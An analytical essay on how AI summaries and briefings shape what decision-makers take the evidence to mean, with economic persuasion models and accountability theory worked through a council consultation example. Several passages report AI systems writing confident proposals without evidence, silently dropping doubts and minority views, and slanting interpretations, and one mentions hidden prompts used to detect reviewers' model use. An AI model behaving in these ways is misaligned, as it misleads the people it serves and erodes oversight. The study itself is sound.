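# AI systems that shape how decision-makers interpret information, and accountability for them

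## How an AI system can shape what a decision-maker understands

Ministers, judges, doctors, police commanders and company boards seldom read all the raw material behind a decision. Staff read it for them and give them a summary, a table or a short list of options, and AI systems now do a growing share of this work. The decision-maker, the person or body with formal power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision, still gives final approval. But the person or system that prepares the material affects what the decision-maker takes the facts to mean, even without recommending anything. This effect is called interpretive influence. It is harder to trace than an arithmetic mistake, so it raises questions of accountability that ordinary data processing does not.

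### One consultation, four roles

Suppose a town council proposes to close its main shopping street to cars, asks residents what they think, and receives 4,000 responses. An AI system could process the responses by counting how many are for, how many are against, and how many come from each postcode. It could interpret them by grouping them into themes and writing a paragraph on each. It could recommend an option, such as closing the street only at weekends. Or it could make the decision by approving that option itself, so that the traffic order goes out without a vote.

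Recommendations and decisions are easy to spot because somebody can point to the sentence or the signature. The boundary between processing and interpretation is harder to identify. A working test is whether two competent people could produce different outputs from the same sources without either being wrong. Counting the responses from one postcode is processing, because if two clerks get 212 and 215, at least one is wrong and a recount will settle it. Filing responses by subject can involve interpretation. If a resident writes, "I drive my mother to the clinic on Tuesdays. Where am I supposed to stop?", one analyst may file the response under parking and another under disabled access, and neither has made a mistake. If 300 letters like it go under parking, the councillors will start looking for somewhere to put a car park, but if they go under disabled access, the councillors will probably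 ask for legal advice. The analyst has set the frame, which is the choice of problem, categories, emphasis and options used to present the information to its reader.

(Interpretation can still be wrong, of course. A summary that reports support where residents objected fails under any reading. The test only says that several outputs can be right.)

Interpretation is a matter of degree, and even counting responses involves some. If 600 of them are identical emails from a campaign website, the council must decide whether to count them as 600 responses or one. Once it has set a rule, anyone can check the count. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) places systems on a scale of "interpretive work", defined as how far a system modifies raw data according to what it scores as important for the final interpretation. A lightly condensed discussion sits low on the scale, and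 a summary that keeps only the points the system ranked as important sits high. As a system moves up the scale, the reader saves effort but depends more on the system's selection.

Cho and colleagues base their model on two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors reading long disputes. The dangers they infer from it are plausible but unmeasured. A selective summary can drop minority opinions and so make a group seem to agree more than it does, and the people it drops may be those whose contributions the system was least able to parse. They also reserve the word "interpretation" for the meaning a human finally arrives at. By that definition, the council's system would do only interpretive work. The distinction is a fair design aim, but it describes less well a committee that reads the themes and never opens the responses.

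Organisation theorists drew a similar distinction long before language models. Daft and Lengel (1986), in *Organizational Information Requirements, Media Richness and Structural Design*, named uncertainty and equivocality as two forces behind information processing in organisations. A table in *Coping with Uncertainty* includes definitions of both. Jay Galbraith defined uncertainty as the gap between the information a task needs and the information the organisation has. Karl Weick described equivocality as "the multiplicity of meanings which can be imposed on a situation". More data closes the gap Galbraith described but does little to resolve equivocality. Another thousand letters about the clinic would leave the council just as unsure whether it had a parking problem or an access problem.

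### Passing on conclusions instead of evidence

James March and Herbert Simon described the basic mechanism in *Organizations* (1958) and called it uncertainty absorption. Someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences instead of the evidence. The next person reads that "residents are mainly worried about trade" and has no direct way to judge how well the residents' letters support that claim. They can check whether the claim is consistent with itself and with other reports, but otherwise they have to trust whoever summarised the letters. March and Simon concluded that people who absorb uncertainty gain influence over the organisation, whatever their rank.

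No large organisation could work without condensing information. The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, which builds on Simon, groups AI models with censuses, market prices and official statistics, because all of them make a complicated world manageable by discarding information. The useful questions are what gets lost and who is harmed by the loss. The essay borrows a case from the historian William Cronon. Grain traders in nineteenth-century Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. These grades let the owners of the grain elevators profit without lying about any particular load. They could mix good wheat with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a scheme that looked purely technical.

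The essay also makes a narrower point about consultations, taken from the political scientist Daniel Berliner, that statistical models give up some performance on rare cases to perform well on average. Language models are therefore good at finding broad patterns in public comments but poor at picking out an unusual comment. Yet a council consults partly to learn things it did not know. If one of the 4,000 letters points out that the planned diversion route floods every winter, it may be the most valuable letter even though it fits no theme.

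Human intermediaries also absorb uncertainty, sometimes with great skill. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026), a summary of research by Paul Leonardi and Virginia Leavell, describes nurses who arrange the transfer of critically ill children to specialist hospitals. The nurses condense measurements, observations and context into a short numerical summary of the patient, and in doing so choose how much doubt to pass on. They risk a premature transfer if they convey too much certainty and a delay in lifesaving care if they convey too little.

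A doctor can call a nurse and ask what she left out, but the reader of an AI-generated summary may not know that anything is missing. *Thinking Through Signs* (2026), a small demonstration, compared how three AI systems condensed the same three academic texts to a quarter of their length. The two systems without special instructions wrote fluent and broadly accurate summaries but did not indicate which arguments they had compressed or which examples they had dropped. AI systems may also drop expressions of doubt. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), text was passed repeatedly from one AI to another, and places and key figures tended to survive while hedges and qualifiers disappeared.

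How certain an AI system's output seems to a decision-maker depends on the staff who present it as well as the software. Leonardi and Leavell studied two planning bodies in the western United States that used the same AI-powered simulation, UrbanSim, to project the effects of policy about twenty years ahead. Planners at the site the study calls Ocean showed the public detailed three-dimensional scenes and spoke of what "will happen". Planners at Mountain limited the detail, used ordinary charts and kept the model subordinate to their own judgment. According to Cambridge Judge Business School, Ocean's audiences came to treat the projection as the future and saw little need for planners, while Mountain's audiences continued to distinguish the projection from the future. The research draws on 110 interviews and more than 72 hours of observation, but it covers only two sites, which may differ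 in other ways. It also concerns the authority of experts and does not establish which body made the better plans.

### Framing and automation bias

Uncertainty absorption explains how a conclusion is passed on, but not why its wording should matter if every word is accurate. The standard reference on that question is Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981).

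Tversky and Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease expected to kill 600. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Most chose the certain option. Another group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and one with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Most of this group chose the gamble. Both groups had the same options, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. The gamble also saves 200 people on average, as many as the certain option. The majority preference changed because the outcomes were described as deaths instead of lives saved, which is known as the framing effect.

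The council's system could accurately report either that seven in ten traders expect to survive the closure or that three in ten expect to go under. The disease problem shows that such a choice of words can change a decision, but it doesn't measure how much an AI summary changes the vote of a committee that has other papers and opinions of its own. When a system writes a real summary, it also chooses which facts to include.

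Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount what contradicts it. Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, psychologists who studied cockpit automation in the 1990s, distinguished errors of commission, in which a person follows a wrong automated instruction, from errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system raised no alert. A councillor who relies on an AI summary may make similar errors, by accepting a mistaken theme or by never thinking about flooding because no theme mentions it.

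Framing and automation bias can add to each other, but they need different remedies. A warning, or practice at spotting the machine's errors, might help a councillor who trusts it too much. These remedies help less when the summary contains no errors, because a careful reader can verify every sentence and still come away thinking the street closure is a question about parking.

### Automating the analysis and leaving the choice

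Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank ranked automation on a ten-level scale, from the human doing everything to the computer doing everything. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later proposed that designers should also ask which function they were automating, and listed four: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can then automate one function heavily and another hardly at all. They also warned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

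The council's four roles fit this scheme only roughly. Counting belongs with acquisition and the simpler kinds of analysis, theming with analysis, and recommendation with the selection of a decision. Approving the option completes the selection, and issuing the traffic order carries it out. The fit is looser at analysis because much of the work on automation grew out of aircraft and control rooms, where analysis often estimates something with a true value, such as whether two planes are on course to collide. A pilot or an investigator can eventually find out whether that estimate was right, but there is no such way to check whether the 300 letters were "really" about parking. So when analysis is heavily automated, the decision-maker can be left choosing among options that follow from an interpretation no one at the council made, even if the choice itself isn't automated and the system looks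 cautious on an engineer's chart.

### From databases to written briefings

Computers have supplied decision-makers with information for decades, and for much of that time they did little interpretation, or at least did it visibly. An official who queried a database chose the question and got back the records that matched. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, an expert system that advised on treating infections by applying several hundred rules taken from specialists. It added up evidence for competing hypotheses and attached a degree of certainty to its conclusions. A doctor who doubted a conclusion could, in principle, inspect the rules that produced it.

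Risk scores moved more of the judgment into a statistical model. A court or benefits office receives a number, or a label such as "high risk", that the model has computed from past cases. The label certainly affects how the reader sees the person in the file. But the score covers one question, which its designers fixed in advance, and everyone can see that it is a score.

Large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and generate text themselves, remove both limits. A user can make a request in ordinary words and receive a response laid out like a human adviser's memo, with headings, an order of importance and a line of explanation. A single sentence of that response can mix roles. For example, "Most respondents oppose the closure, chiefly because they fear for local shops" combines a count that anyone can check with a reading of motives on which competent analysts might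 differ, and its grammar doesn't distinguish the two. These systems can also explain what an institution's own policies imply. The Knight First Amendment Institute cites reporting that a senior Pentagon official wants staff to use AI agents to check proposed actions against the national defence strategy, which would require the agents to interpret a deliberately general document.

AI use has spread fast, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. That figure covers every kind of use, including homework and coding, so it doesn't show how many official decisions rely on AI-generated text.

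### Who has to answer, and to whom

Some commentators think the law has fallen behind this change. In *Why governing AI means governing cognition*, published on the World Economic Forum's site in March 2026, Pramod argues that language models act as intermediaries in decisions and influence how people frame problems and rank options. She writes that the European Union's data protection regulation and its AI Act "were not designed for systems that actively shape how information is interpreted". The article carries a notice that the views are the author's alone, and it examines no provision of either law. Her claim has some force as an account of the rules' origins, since data protection law grew up around records about people. But it goes too far about the AI Act, which mentions automation bias by name and treats some merely preparatory uses more lightly than uses that materially influence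 a decision. It is harder to say whether those provisions cover a set of consultation themes.

Pramod also calls for "clear lines of accountability", a phrase that can mean almost anything. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens criticised this vagueness and offered a definition narrow enough to apply. His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist, can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but may still get a wrong put right. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this arrangement accountability as a mechanism and distinguishes it from accountability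 as a virtue, the general good quality people mean when they call an official accountable.

The council would be transparent if it published all 4,000 responses beside the AI-written summary. To be accountable under this definition, it would also have to answer to a particular forum, such as its scrutiny committee, that can demand an explanation of the decision from the council leader, question it and act if it is unsatisfactory.

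The forum mostly works after the event, and it needs facts. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes the political scientist Johan Olsen, for whom accountability includes "establishing facts" as well as assigning responsibility and judging the reasons given. If the scrutiny committee works from the same summary the leader used, it will also find 300 complaints about parking unless somebody checks the letters.

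## Formal models of influence over a decision someone else makes

A council leader who signs a traffic order is accountable for it, but her signature doesn't show how much others influenced her decision. Economists have studied this problem with simple mathematical models in which one party has the right to decide and another supplies information. The models describe three sources of influence: knowing more than the decision-maker, choosing which evidence to gather, and explaining evidence that both parties can see. A short calculation shows a fourth source, which arises when many decision-makers rely on the same adviser.

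### Knowing more than the decision-maker

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In the model, a decision-maker and an adviser look into the same set of projects. The decision-maker has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e. Each otherwise learns nothing. If the decision-maker is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser proposes. If only the adviser is informed, he proposes the project he likes best and the decision-maker approves it. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead.

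The adviser therefore effectively decides with probability (1 − E)e, the chance that he is informed and the decision-maker isn't. If e is 0.9 and she masters 60% of her files, he effectively makes 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%, of the decisions. If her workload grows until she masters only 20%, his share doubles to 72%, even though the rules about who decides haven't changed.

She has good reason to approve his proposal. Some of the projects would do her serious harm, so choosing blindly is worse than doing nothing, while his favourite will on average do her some good. How much good depends on how closely their interests match, which Aghion and Tirole represent by α, the fraction of her best possible benefit that she can expect from his favourite project. Ignoring the time she spends, she can expect a fraction E + (1 − E)eα of that best benefit. If α is 0.9, the fall in E from 0.6 to 0.2 reduces her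 expected benefit only from 92% of the maximum to 85%. If α is 0.5, it drops from 78% to 56%.

The decision-maker also chooses how hard to work to inform herself. Because she can get αe by following the adviser, reading the file herself adds only 1 − αe. With α at 0.8, improving the adviser from e = 0.5 to e = 0.9 cuts the value of her own reading from 0.60 to 0.28. A busy decision-maker therefore has good reason to read less when her adviser is good. In extensions of the model, she also checks less when she has more people to supervise or less time to decide.

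The decision-maker's formal power is still useful when she knows nothing. In one variant, she withholds approval until the adviser discloses evidence that rules out a harmful project, which works only if she can verify what he discloses. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) similarly argues that human approval of AI recommendations is meaningful only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks and override the result.

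Park (2026) applies the distinction to AI in *Behavioural feasible set*, arguing that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. But the theory largely predates modern AI, as *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) points out, and parts of it fit software badly. Aghion and Tirole's adviser works harder when his superior overrules him less often, which partly makes up for her loss of control. Software has no such incentive, so it is reasonable to hold e at 0.9 while E falls, but the superior loses the compensating benefit.

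The adviser in the formal model also admits when he has found nothing, but a language model may write a confident proposal anyway. If it always does so and the decision-maker can't tell the difference, she will follow its proposal in all of the 80% of cases where she is uninformed. In 8% of all cases (0.8 × 0.1), she will follow a proposal that the language model wrote despite having found nothing.

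The model also takes the list of projects as given. It is therefore better suited to a system that recommends an option than to one that sorts letters into themes, because the themes help determine which options people think of.

### Choosing which evidence to gather

Even a decision-maker who reads all the evidence she is given and reasons perfectly still depends on what someone else chose to investigate. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, illustrate this with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially believes there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. She considers wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals equally bad, so she convicts if she believes the chance of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He designs the investigation, deciding whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what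 to ask an expert witness. But he must report the full results honestly, and the judge knows exactly how he designed the investigation.

Suppose 30 of 100 such defendants are guilty. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation and convict only the 30 after a perfect one. The prosecutor's best design returns a "guilty" result for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and clears the other 40. A "guilty" result is then right half the time, which is just often enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60 people, knowing that only 30 of them are guilty.

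Under the rules of probability, the prosecutor cannot raise the judge's average estimate of guilt. Across the 100 cases, her estimates still add up to 30 guilty people (60 at 50%, 40 at zero). He gains because clearing 40 defendants loses him no convictions, as she would have acquitted them anyway. The judge gains nothing, because she reaches the right verdict in 70 of the 100 cases, as many as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence.

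Robertson objects that the model treats the two errors as equal, whereas real judges weigh a wrongful conviction more heavily than a wrongful acquittal. He finds that the prosecutor benefits even when the judge is extremely averse to wrongful convictions, provided the prosecutor doesn't underestimate her aversion. But a stricter standard shrinks the effect. If the judge required 90% certainty, the best design would produce about 33 convictions, only three of them wrongful. If the prosecutor kept his old design, the judge would convict nobody, because a "guilty" result would still mean only a 50% chance of guilt.

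An agency that commissions an AI screening tool and sets its alert threshold has some of the prosecutor's power. It can choose a tool that misses few offenders but flags many innocent people, and telling caseworkers the error rates won't necessarily remove the agency's influence. But knowing the design can matter a great deal. If the judge who requires 90% certainty wrongly believes that the original investigation never implicates an innocent person, she will convict all 60, half of them wrongly. Had she known the true error rates, she would have convicted none. Readers of an AI summary are more often in her position, since they seldom know what the system tends to leave out.

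### Explaining evidence that everyone can see

The prosecutor influences the judge through the facts he looks for. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who can't add, hide or change any facts and can only propose an account of how they arose. Such an account, called a "model" in the paper, gives the probability of the data under each possible state of the world. The audience has prior beliefs about the world but doesn't invent accounts of its own. It adopts whichever account it has heard that makes the data most probable. Of the economists' models, this one comes closest to describing influence over how people interpret information.

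Suppose a council's bus contractor missed its punctuality target for three quarters and then met it for three, and the councillors must decide whether to renew the contract. They start by treating every value of the contractor's success rate θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely. One account is that the rate has stayed the same throughout. Under that account, the probability of this exact sequence is the integral of θ³(1 − θ)³ from 0 to 1, which is 1/140. The forecast probability of meeting the target next quarter is (S + 1)/(K + 2), where S is the number of successes in the K quarters that count. Here all six quarters count, so the forecast is 4/8, or 50%.

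Another account is that something changed after the third quarter, perhaps because a new depot manager arrived, so only the last three quarters count towards the forecast. Three failures in a row and three successes in a row each have a chance of 1/4, so the whole sequence has a chance of 1/16. The forecast becomes 80%. The councillors adopt this account because it makes the record almost nine times as probable as the first does. Nobody has altered the figures, and the record doesn't show whether the manager made any difference.

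The working-paper version, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), distinguishes persuasion by interpretation from cherry-picking. In the late 1990s, a stock analyst who cherry-picked would have quoted one excellent year of company earnings. An analyst who persuaded by interpretation would have invited investors to look at every year and notice how different the latest ones were. More data may not protect the audience, because a longer record contains more points at which somebody can claim that things changed.

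If the councillors made a mistake, it was ignoring how many accounts were available. A single change could have occurred at any of five places, and each possibility fits the record better than a constant rate does.

| Account of the six quarters | Chance of the record | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Same rate throughout | 1/140 | 50% |
| Changed after quarter 1 | 1/120 | 57% |
| Changed after quarter 2 | 1/60 | 67% |
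| Changed after quarter 3 | 1/16 | 80% |
| Changed after quarter 4 | 1/60 | 75% |
| Changed after quarter 5 | 1/120 | 67% |

Before looking at the record, a more careful councillor might give even odds to "no change" and "one change", and treat the five possible dates as equally likely. The record is then about three times as probable under a change as under a constant rate, and weighing all six accounts together gives a forecast of 69%. The rest of the rise to 80% came from picking the date in hindsight. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that audiences don't make this correction, which they note is hard even for scientists.

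Persuasion of this kind has limits. Schwartzstein and Sunderam imagine an investor, Pat, who believes that 20% of managed funds are good and will invest in one if he is at least 50% confident that it is good. The fund on offer did well last year. Pat thinks that good funds do well 75% of the time and bad ones 25%, so he saw a 35% chance of this result, and it raises his confidence to 43%. A broker might claim that good funds always do well and bad ones never do. Pat would reject this claim because it gives the result only a 20% chance, so his own account explains it better. The strongest claim he will accept is that good funds always do well and bad ones do well about 19% of the time. That claim raises his confidence to 57%, and he invests.

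That ceiling is Pat's starting belief divided by the probability he gave to what he saw, or 20/35. People are therefore easiest to persuade when their own explanation fits badly, or when they have none. Hearing the truth from somebody else may not protect people, because a false account can fit the past better than the true one. Rival persuaders don't reliably protect them either, since competition favours accounts that fit the past too well and leave everyone believing roughly what they believed before. A persuader facing a varied audience does better with private messages tailored to each person than with one public statement. This result is relevant to chatbots, which, unlike a printed report, can give each councillor a separate explanation.

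People can still be better off when someone else interprets information for them. In their *Online Appendix*, Schwartzstein and Sunderam split the effect of persuasion into an information part, the value of having the true account instead of one's own, and a framing part, the effect of receiving the persuader's account instead of the true one. A patient who can't read a test result may do better with a doctor's slightly slanted explanation than with the bare numbers. Similarly, an AI summary may frame 4,000 letters badly and still leave the councillors better informed than if they had tried to interpret the letters themselves.

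### Five ministries with the same adviser

The work above considers one adviser at a time. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), Alexandra Dobra-Kiel, a strategy director at Serviceplan Group, argues that AI creates one danger within organisations and another across them.

She calls the first frame "compression". Staff used to form a view of a problem through discussion and argument, but AI now produces a coherent one in minutes at almost no cost. Evaluating that view critically takes as much effort as before, so the organisation has less reason to look for alternatives, and rival interpretations start to seem like delays. The argument resembles Aghion and Tirole's result that a better adviser lowers the value to the decision-maker of studying the problem independently. It also involves the cost of producing a persuasive message,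 which relatively few theories of persuasion consider, according to *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024).

Frame convergence is the danger that arises across organisations when many of them use the same foundation models, the general-purpose AI models that other products run on. Dobra-Kiel argues that even organisations with different data may then organise it in similar ways and develop similar blind spots, so that their errors become correlated.

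Correlated errors make it more likely that every decision-maker misses the same problem. Suppose five ministries each have a 10% chance of missing a problem. If they err independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or 1 in 100,000. If they all rely wholly on one AI model, they either all miss it or all catch it, so the chance that all five miss it is 1 in 10. The expected number of ministries that miss it is 0.5 in both cases, and an audit that checked each ministry's error rate separately would find no difference.

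Sharing a model helps when a policy works only if every ministry gets its own part right. The chance that at least one ministry misses the problem is 41% if they err independently and 10% if they share the model. Sharing does harm when one ministry's warning would be enough to alert the others. The chance of such a warning is much of the reason for asking several bodies to look at the same question.

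Partial dependence also produces the effect. If the ministries share the model on only one problem in ten and judge the others independently, the chance that all five miss a given problem is still about 1 in 100, a thousand times what it would be if they judged every problem independently.

Dobra-Kiel's article makes an argument but does not measure compression or convergence. Its figures concern adoption, such as the 88% of organisations that used AI in at least one business function in 2025. The correlation between ministries would depend on their staff, data and instructions, and on how similar the models' outputs are, which only tests can establish. People also converge without AI. In a later paper on how people exchange interpretations, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that each person adopts the best-fitting account in their network. They find that for many kinds of network this leaves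 beliefs closer to where they began.

### A slant without a goal

The persuader in these models has a goal, as when the prosecutor wants convictions or the broker wants a sale. If a vendor or an agency designs an AI system to push decisions one way, the models apply with that designer as the persuader. But a system can also lean consistently in one direction when nobody intended it to and the system has no aim of its own.

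Suppose a summarising system organises any record around a turning point. It describes the bus contractor's three failures followed by three successes as a recovery, and the councillors forecast an 80% chance of success. It describes a second contractor's three successes followed by three failures as a collapse, and they forecast 20%. The system uses the turning point for both contractors, whereas a lobbyist for bus companies would have used it for the first and stressed the whole record for the second, which leads to a 50% forecast.

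The theory's predictions about how the councillors respond still apply when the system has no target. In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's main model, the audience ignores the persuader's motives and judges the account only by how well it fits, so an unintended account changes beliefs as much as a calculated one. What no longer applies is the theory's prediction of what a persuader will choose. Sixty convictions is the most a prosecutor can obtain by designing the investigation perfectly, and a system with no target would reach that figure only by accident. Asking who benefits also becomes less useful. The habit helps one contractor and hurts the other, so an investigator would have to compare many summaries to find it.

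The persuader in Aina's *Tailored Stories* still has a goal, but his position is closer to a software vendor's. He supplies interpretations without controlling or even knowing what the audience will observe, much as a vendor configures a system before any office gives it a document.

Park, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, models how far an organisation's own instructions can slant a system's recommendations. He treats alignment, the training by which vendors fit a model to values such as safety and honesty, as a limit on that slant. He measures the slant by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. If a system recommends one option in 90% of runs under neutral wording, bringing it to even odds takes a shift of 0.51 units. The shift needed is 1.61 units from 99% and 2.76 from 99.9%. A strong initial leaning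 may therefore be impossible to reverse, however good the prompt.

These thresholds follow from the definition and don't show how much movement any vendor allows. In Park's additional tests on business scenarios, an open model from Meta became substantially less able to change its recommendation after alignment training. The evidence for commercial systems is indirect because outsiders can't compare the versions before and after alignment training. Some rigidity is desirable, since a limit that blocks a legitimate change of priorities may also block a harmful recommendation.

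### Real decision-makers

In *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs*, Qiao (2026) tested the assumption that people adopt whichever account best fits the evidence. Laboratory participants saw a coloured ball drawn from one of two urns and were asked which urn it came from. The urns were in one of two carts, and what the colour indicated about the urn depended on which cart it was, which participants couldn't see. More than 60% behaved as if they averaged the two possible readings of the colour. About 17% relied on the reading that best fitted the ball, a share that rose to about a third under different statistical assumptions.

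Qiao reports that an earlier experiment by Aina and Schneider (2025) found the opposite ranking: the most common rule was to put full weight on the best-fitting account. Participants in that experiment could see what each account predicted, unlike Qiao's. This difference may or may not explain the conflicting results. An AI briefing usually resembles the earlier design, because it gives the reader the conclusion along with the interpretation.

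Even if the councillors gave the constant-rate account and the quarter-three account equal weight at the start and then averaged them, their forecast would fall only from 80% to 77%. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that averaging makes people easier to persuade in some situations and harder in others. Qiao's participants who averaged were also less swayed by their own interests. When one urn paid more, they raised their estimate of that urn by 0.5 percentage points, compared with 8.4 points for those who relied on a single reading.

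A task with urns leaves out most of what surrounds an official decision. Ministers have colleagues, experience and opponents, and can think of interpretations that nobody has proposed to them. The models also don't include the value of E for a busy minister, or how often a committee accepts the themes it receives. Aghion and Tirole suggest measuring real authority by counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, allowing for proposals that subordinates never make because they expect a refusal. An office could count how often officials overrule an AI system's recommendations. Counting how often they reject its frames would be much harder, because a councillor who never saw the letters grouped under disabled access would have had no reason to reject the grouping under parking.

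## Who answers when a system has framed the question

Suppose the council closes the shopping street after reading the AI-written themes. In the first wet winter the diversion route floods, as one of the 4,000 letters had warned, and residents complain that they can no longer reach the clinic. The scrutiny committee calls in the council leader to explain. The explanation she can give depends on which role the system played.

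### What each role leaves to check

| Role of the system | What people can check afterwards | Who knew enough to check at the time | What the committee can ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting responses | Whether the total is right | Any clerk with the files | Is the figure correct, and did anyone recount? |
| Sorting them into themes | Whether the sentences match the letters, and, by going back to the letters, what is missing | Only someone who had read many of the letters | Why these themes, and what did they leave out? |
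| Recommending weekend closure | The stated reasons and the listed alternatives | The councillors, for the options on the list | Why did you follow the recommendation? |
| Approving the closure | The order and the instructions behind it | Whoever gave the system that power | Who allowed a system to decide this? |

If a count is wrong, the committee can point to the error and to somebody who should have checked it. But a set of themes can omit the flood warning even when every sentence about parking and trade is true, so the committee has no false statement to point to. The leader can't explain why she gave the warning no weight, because she never saw it. The committee can fairly ask why she relied on the summary, but that was a separate decision, which she may have made months earlier or never consciously made.

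She could have asked staff to read a random sample of 200 letters. Roughly 15 would have been about the clinic, enough for an alert reader to question the parking label. But the sample would have had only a 5% chance of including the one letter about flooding. Reading all 4,000 at two minutes each would have taken 133 hours, and the council bought the system to avoid that work.

Accountability can therefore be harder to establish when a system only interprets information than when it also makes the decision. If the system had issued the traffic order itself, everyone would know that a machine had decided, and the committee could ask who allowed it to. The system's interpretation is harder to notice, and because the leader signed the order, the whole judgment looks like hers.

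A record that the council used AI won't settle who answers for that judgment. In *When No One Owns the Judgment*, Ye (2026) uses the term "unowned judgment" for an evaluation or decision that AI has shaped and that no person or institution can answer for. One of Ye's examples is ICML, a machine-learning conference that barred some of its 2026 reviewers from using language models. The organisers used hidden prompts to find suspected violations and rejected hundreds of submissions. Ye points out that detecting a model's involvement doesn't show which parts of a review the reviewer delegated, or whether he could defend them.

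Ye would ask whether someone understands the judgment, endorses it and will take responsibility for correcting it. The council leader could pass that test for every theme she read. The test works less well for the flood letter, because she can't endorse or reject a choice she doesn't know anyone has made.

### Authority that begins before the decision

Consultation themes at least summarise what residents wrote, but other systems help define what a decision is about. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that an AI system's authority often begins before any final decision, when need becomes a predicted cost, merit a score and risk a probability.

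Suppose a council ranks applicants for home care by how much the system expects their care to cost. A woman whose daughter looks after her unpaid will rank low, however much help she needs, because her care will cost the council little. A caseworker who checks the prediction will find it accurate. The decision to use cost as a measure of need harmed her, and someone may have made it years before she applied.

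Ji also criticises research on human oversight for focusing more on whether operators such as caseworkers exercise good judgment than on whether applicants can challenge the terms of that judgment. Schemes that tell people what they would have to change to get a different result usually start from a target that somebody has already set. But Ji mainly discusses how AI affects people's choices about their own lives, such as what to study. The argument is philosophical and doesn't show how often public bodies adopt such categories without debate.

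*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further and proposes treating certain advanced AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. The proposal is based on what the systems do, and the paper takes no position on whether AI is conscious or a person. It notes that agencies increasingly use AI to generate and interpret policy, while the legal standards for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume a human official.

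Calling an AI system an actor helps to map who has power, but it doesn't identify anyone who can answer to a forum. A company can be held to account even though it isn't human, because a court can seize its assets and a committee can question its directors. An AI system has no assets or directors, and calling it an actor could give the people behind it something to blame.

### The person who signs

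The traditional answer is that whoever makes the decision answers for all of it, including the advice. AICD's *Decision-making in the age of AI* (2026), published on the website of the Australian Institute of Company Directors, applies this rule to companies: management owns decisions, boards oversee how managers make them, and people remain responsible for interpreting and challenging what AI produces. (Yellow Canary, a payroll compliance firm, sponsored the article, so it isn't necessarily the institute's policy.)

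There is a good case for this rule. A minister can't usually escape criticism by blaming a civil servant's briefing, and letting her blame software would be stranger still. The rule gives the forum one person to question and gives that person a reason to check the system's output. That reason matters because, in Aghion and Tirole's model, the decision-maker reads less as her adviser improves. Rules that require an organisation to name a responsible person rely on the same reasoning.

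But a duty to explain doesn't give anyone the knowledge to do so. AICD's article concedes that people can easily rely on structured, ready-to-use information without examining how it was produced. Putting a human in charge doesn't tell her what to look for either. According to *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026), an instruction such as "complex cases go to a human" leaves complexity undefined. A better instruction is to pass a case to a human when the system can't reliably determine what type of need a customer has, because this states what the human must resolve. The council could similarly ask an officer to decide whether any group of letters raises a question of disabled access. That would help with the clinic, but not with the flood letter unless somebody had also thought to ask about flooding.

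People may also feel less responsible when a system narrows their choices. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw an AI system that limited them to six, four, two or one possible actions. Those left with one action felt less morally responsible if a crash occurred, but their views of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change. However, the experiment measured feelings, and its system removed options openly, whereas a summary leaves its reader free to choose anything she can think of.

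*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a survey of risks, cites evidence that human operators blame themselves disproportionately for failures but credit successes to the whole team. It also describes "moral outsourcing", in which decision-makers use seemingly objective AI recommendations to distance themselves from responsibility. The two patterns could appear in different people, or in the same person before and after an inquiry starts.

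Madeleine Clare Elish objects to the traditional rule on grounds of fairness. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the human in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The nearest human becomes a moral crumple zone, protecting the technology's reputation by taking the blame for a failure over which they had limited control.

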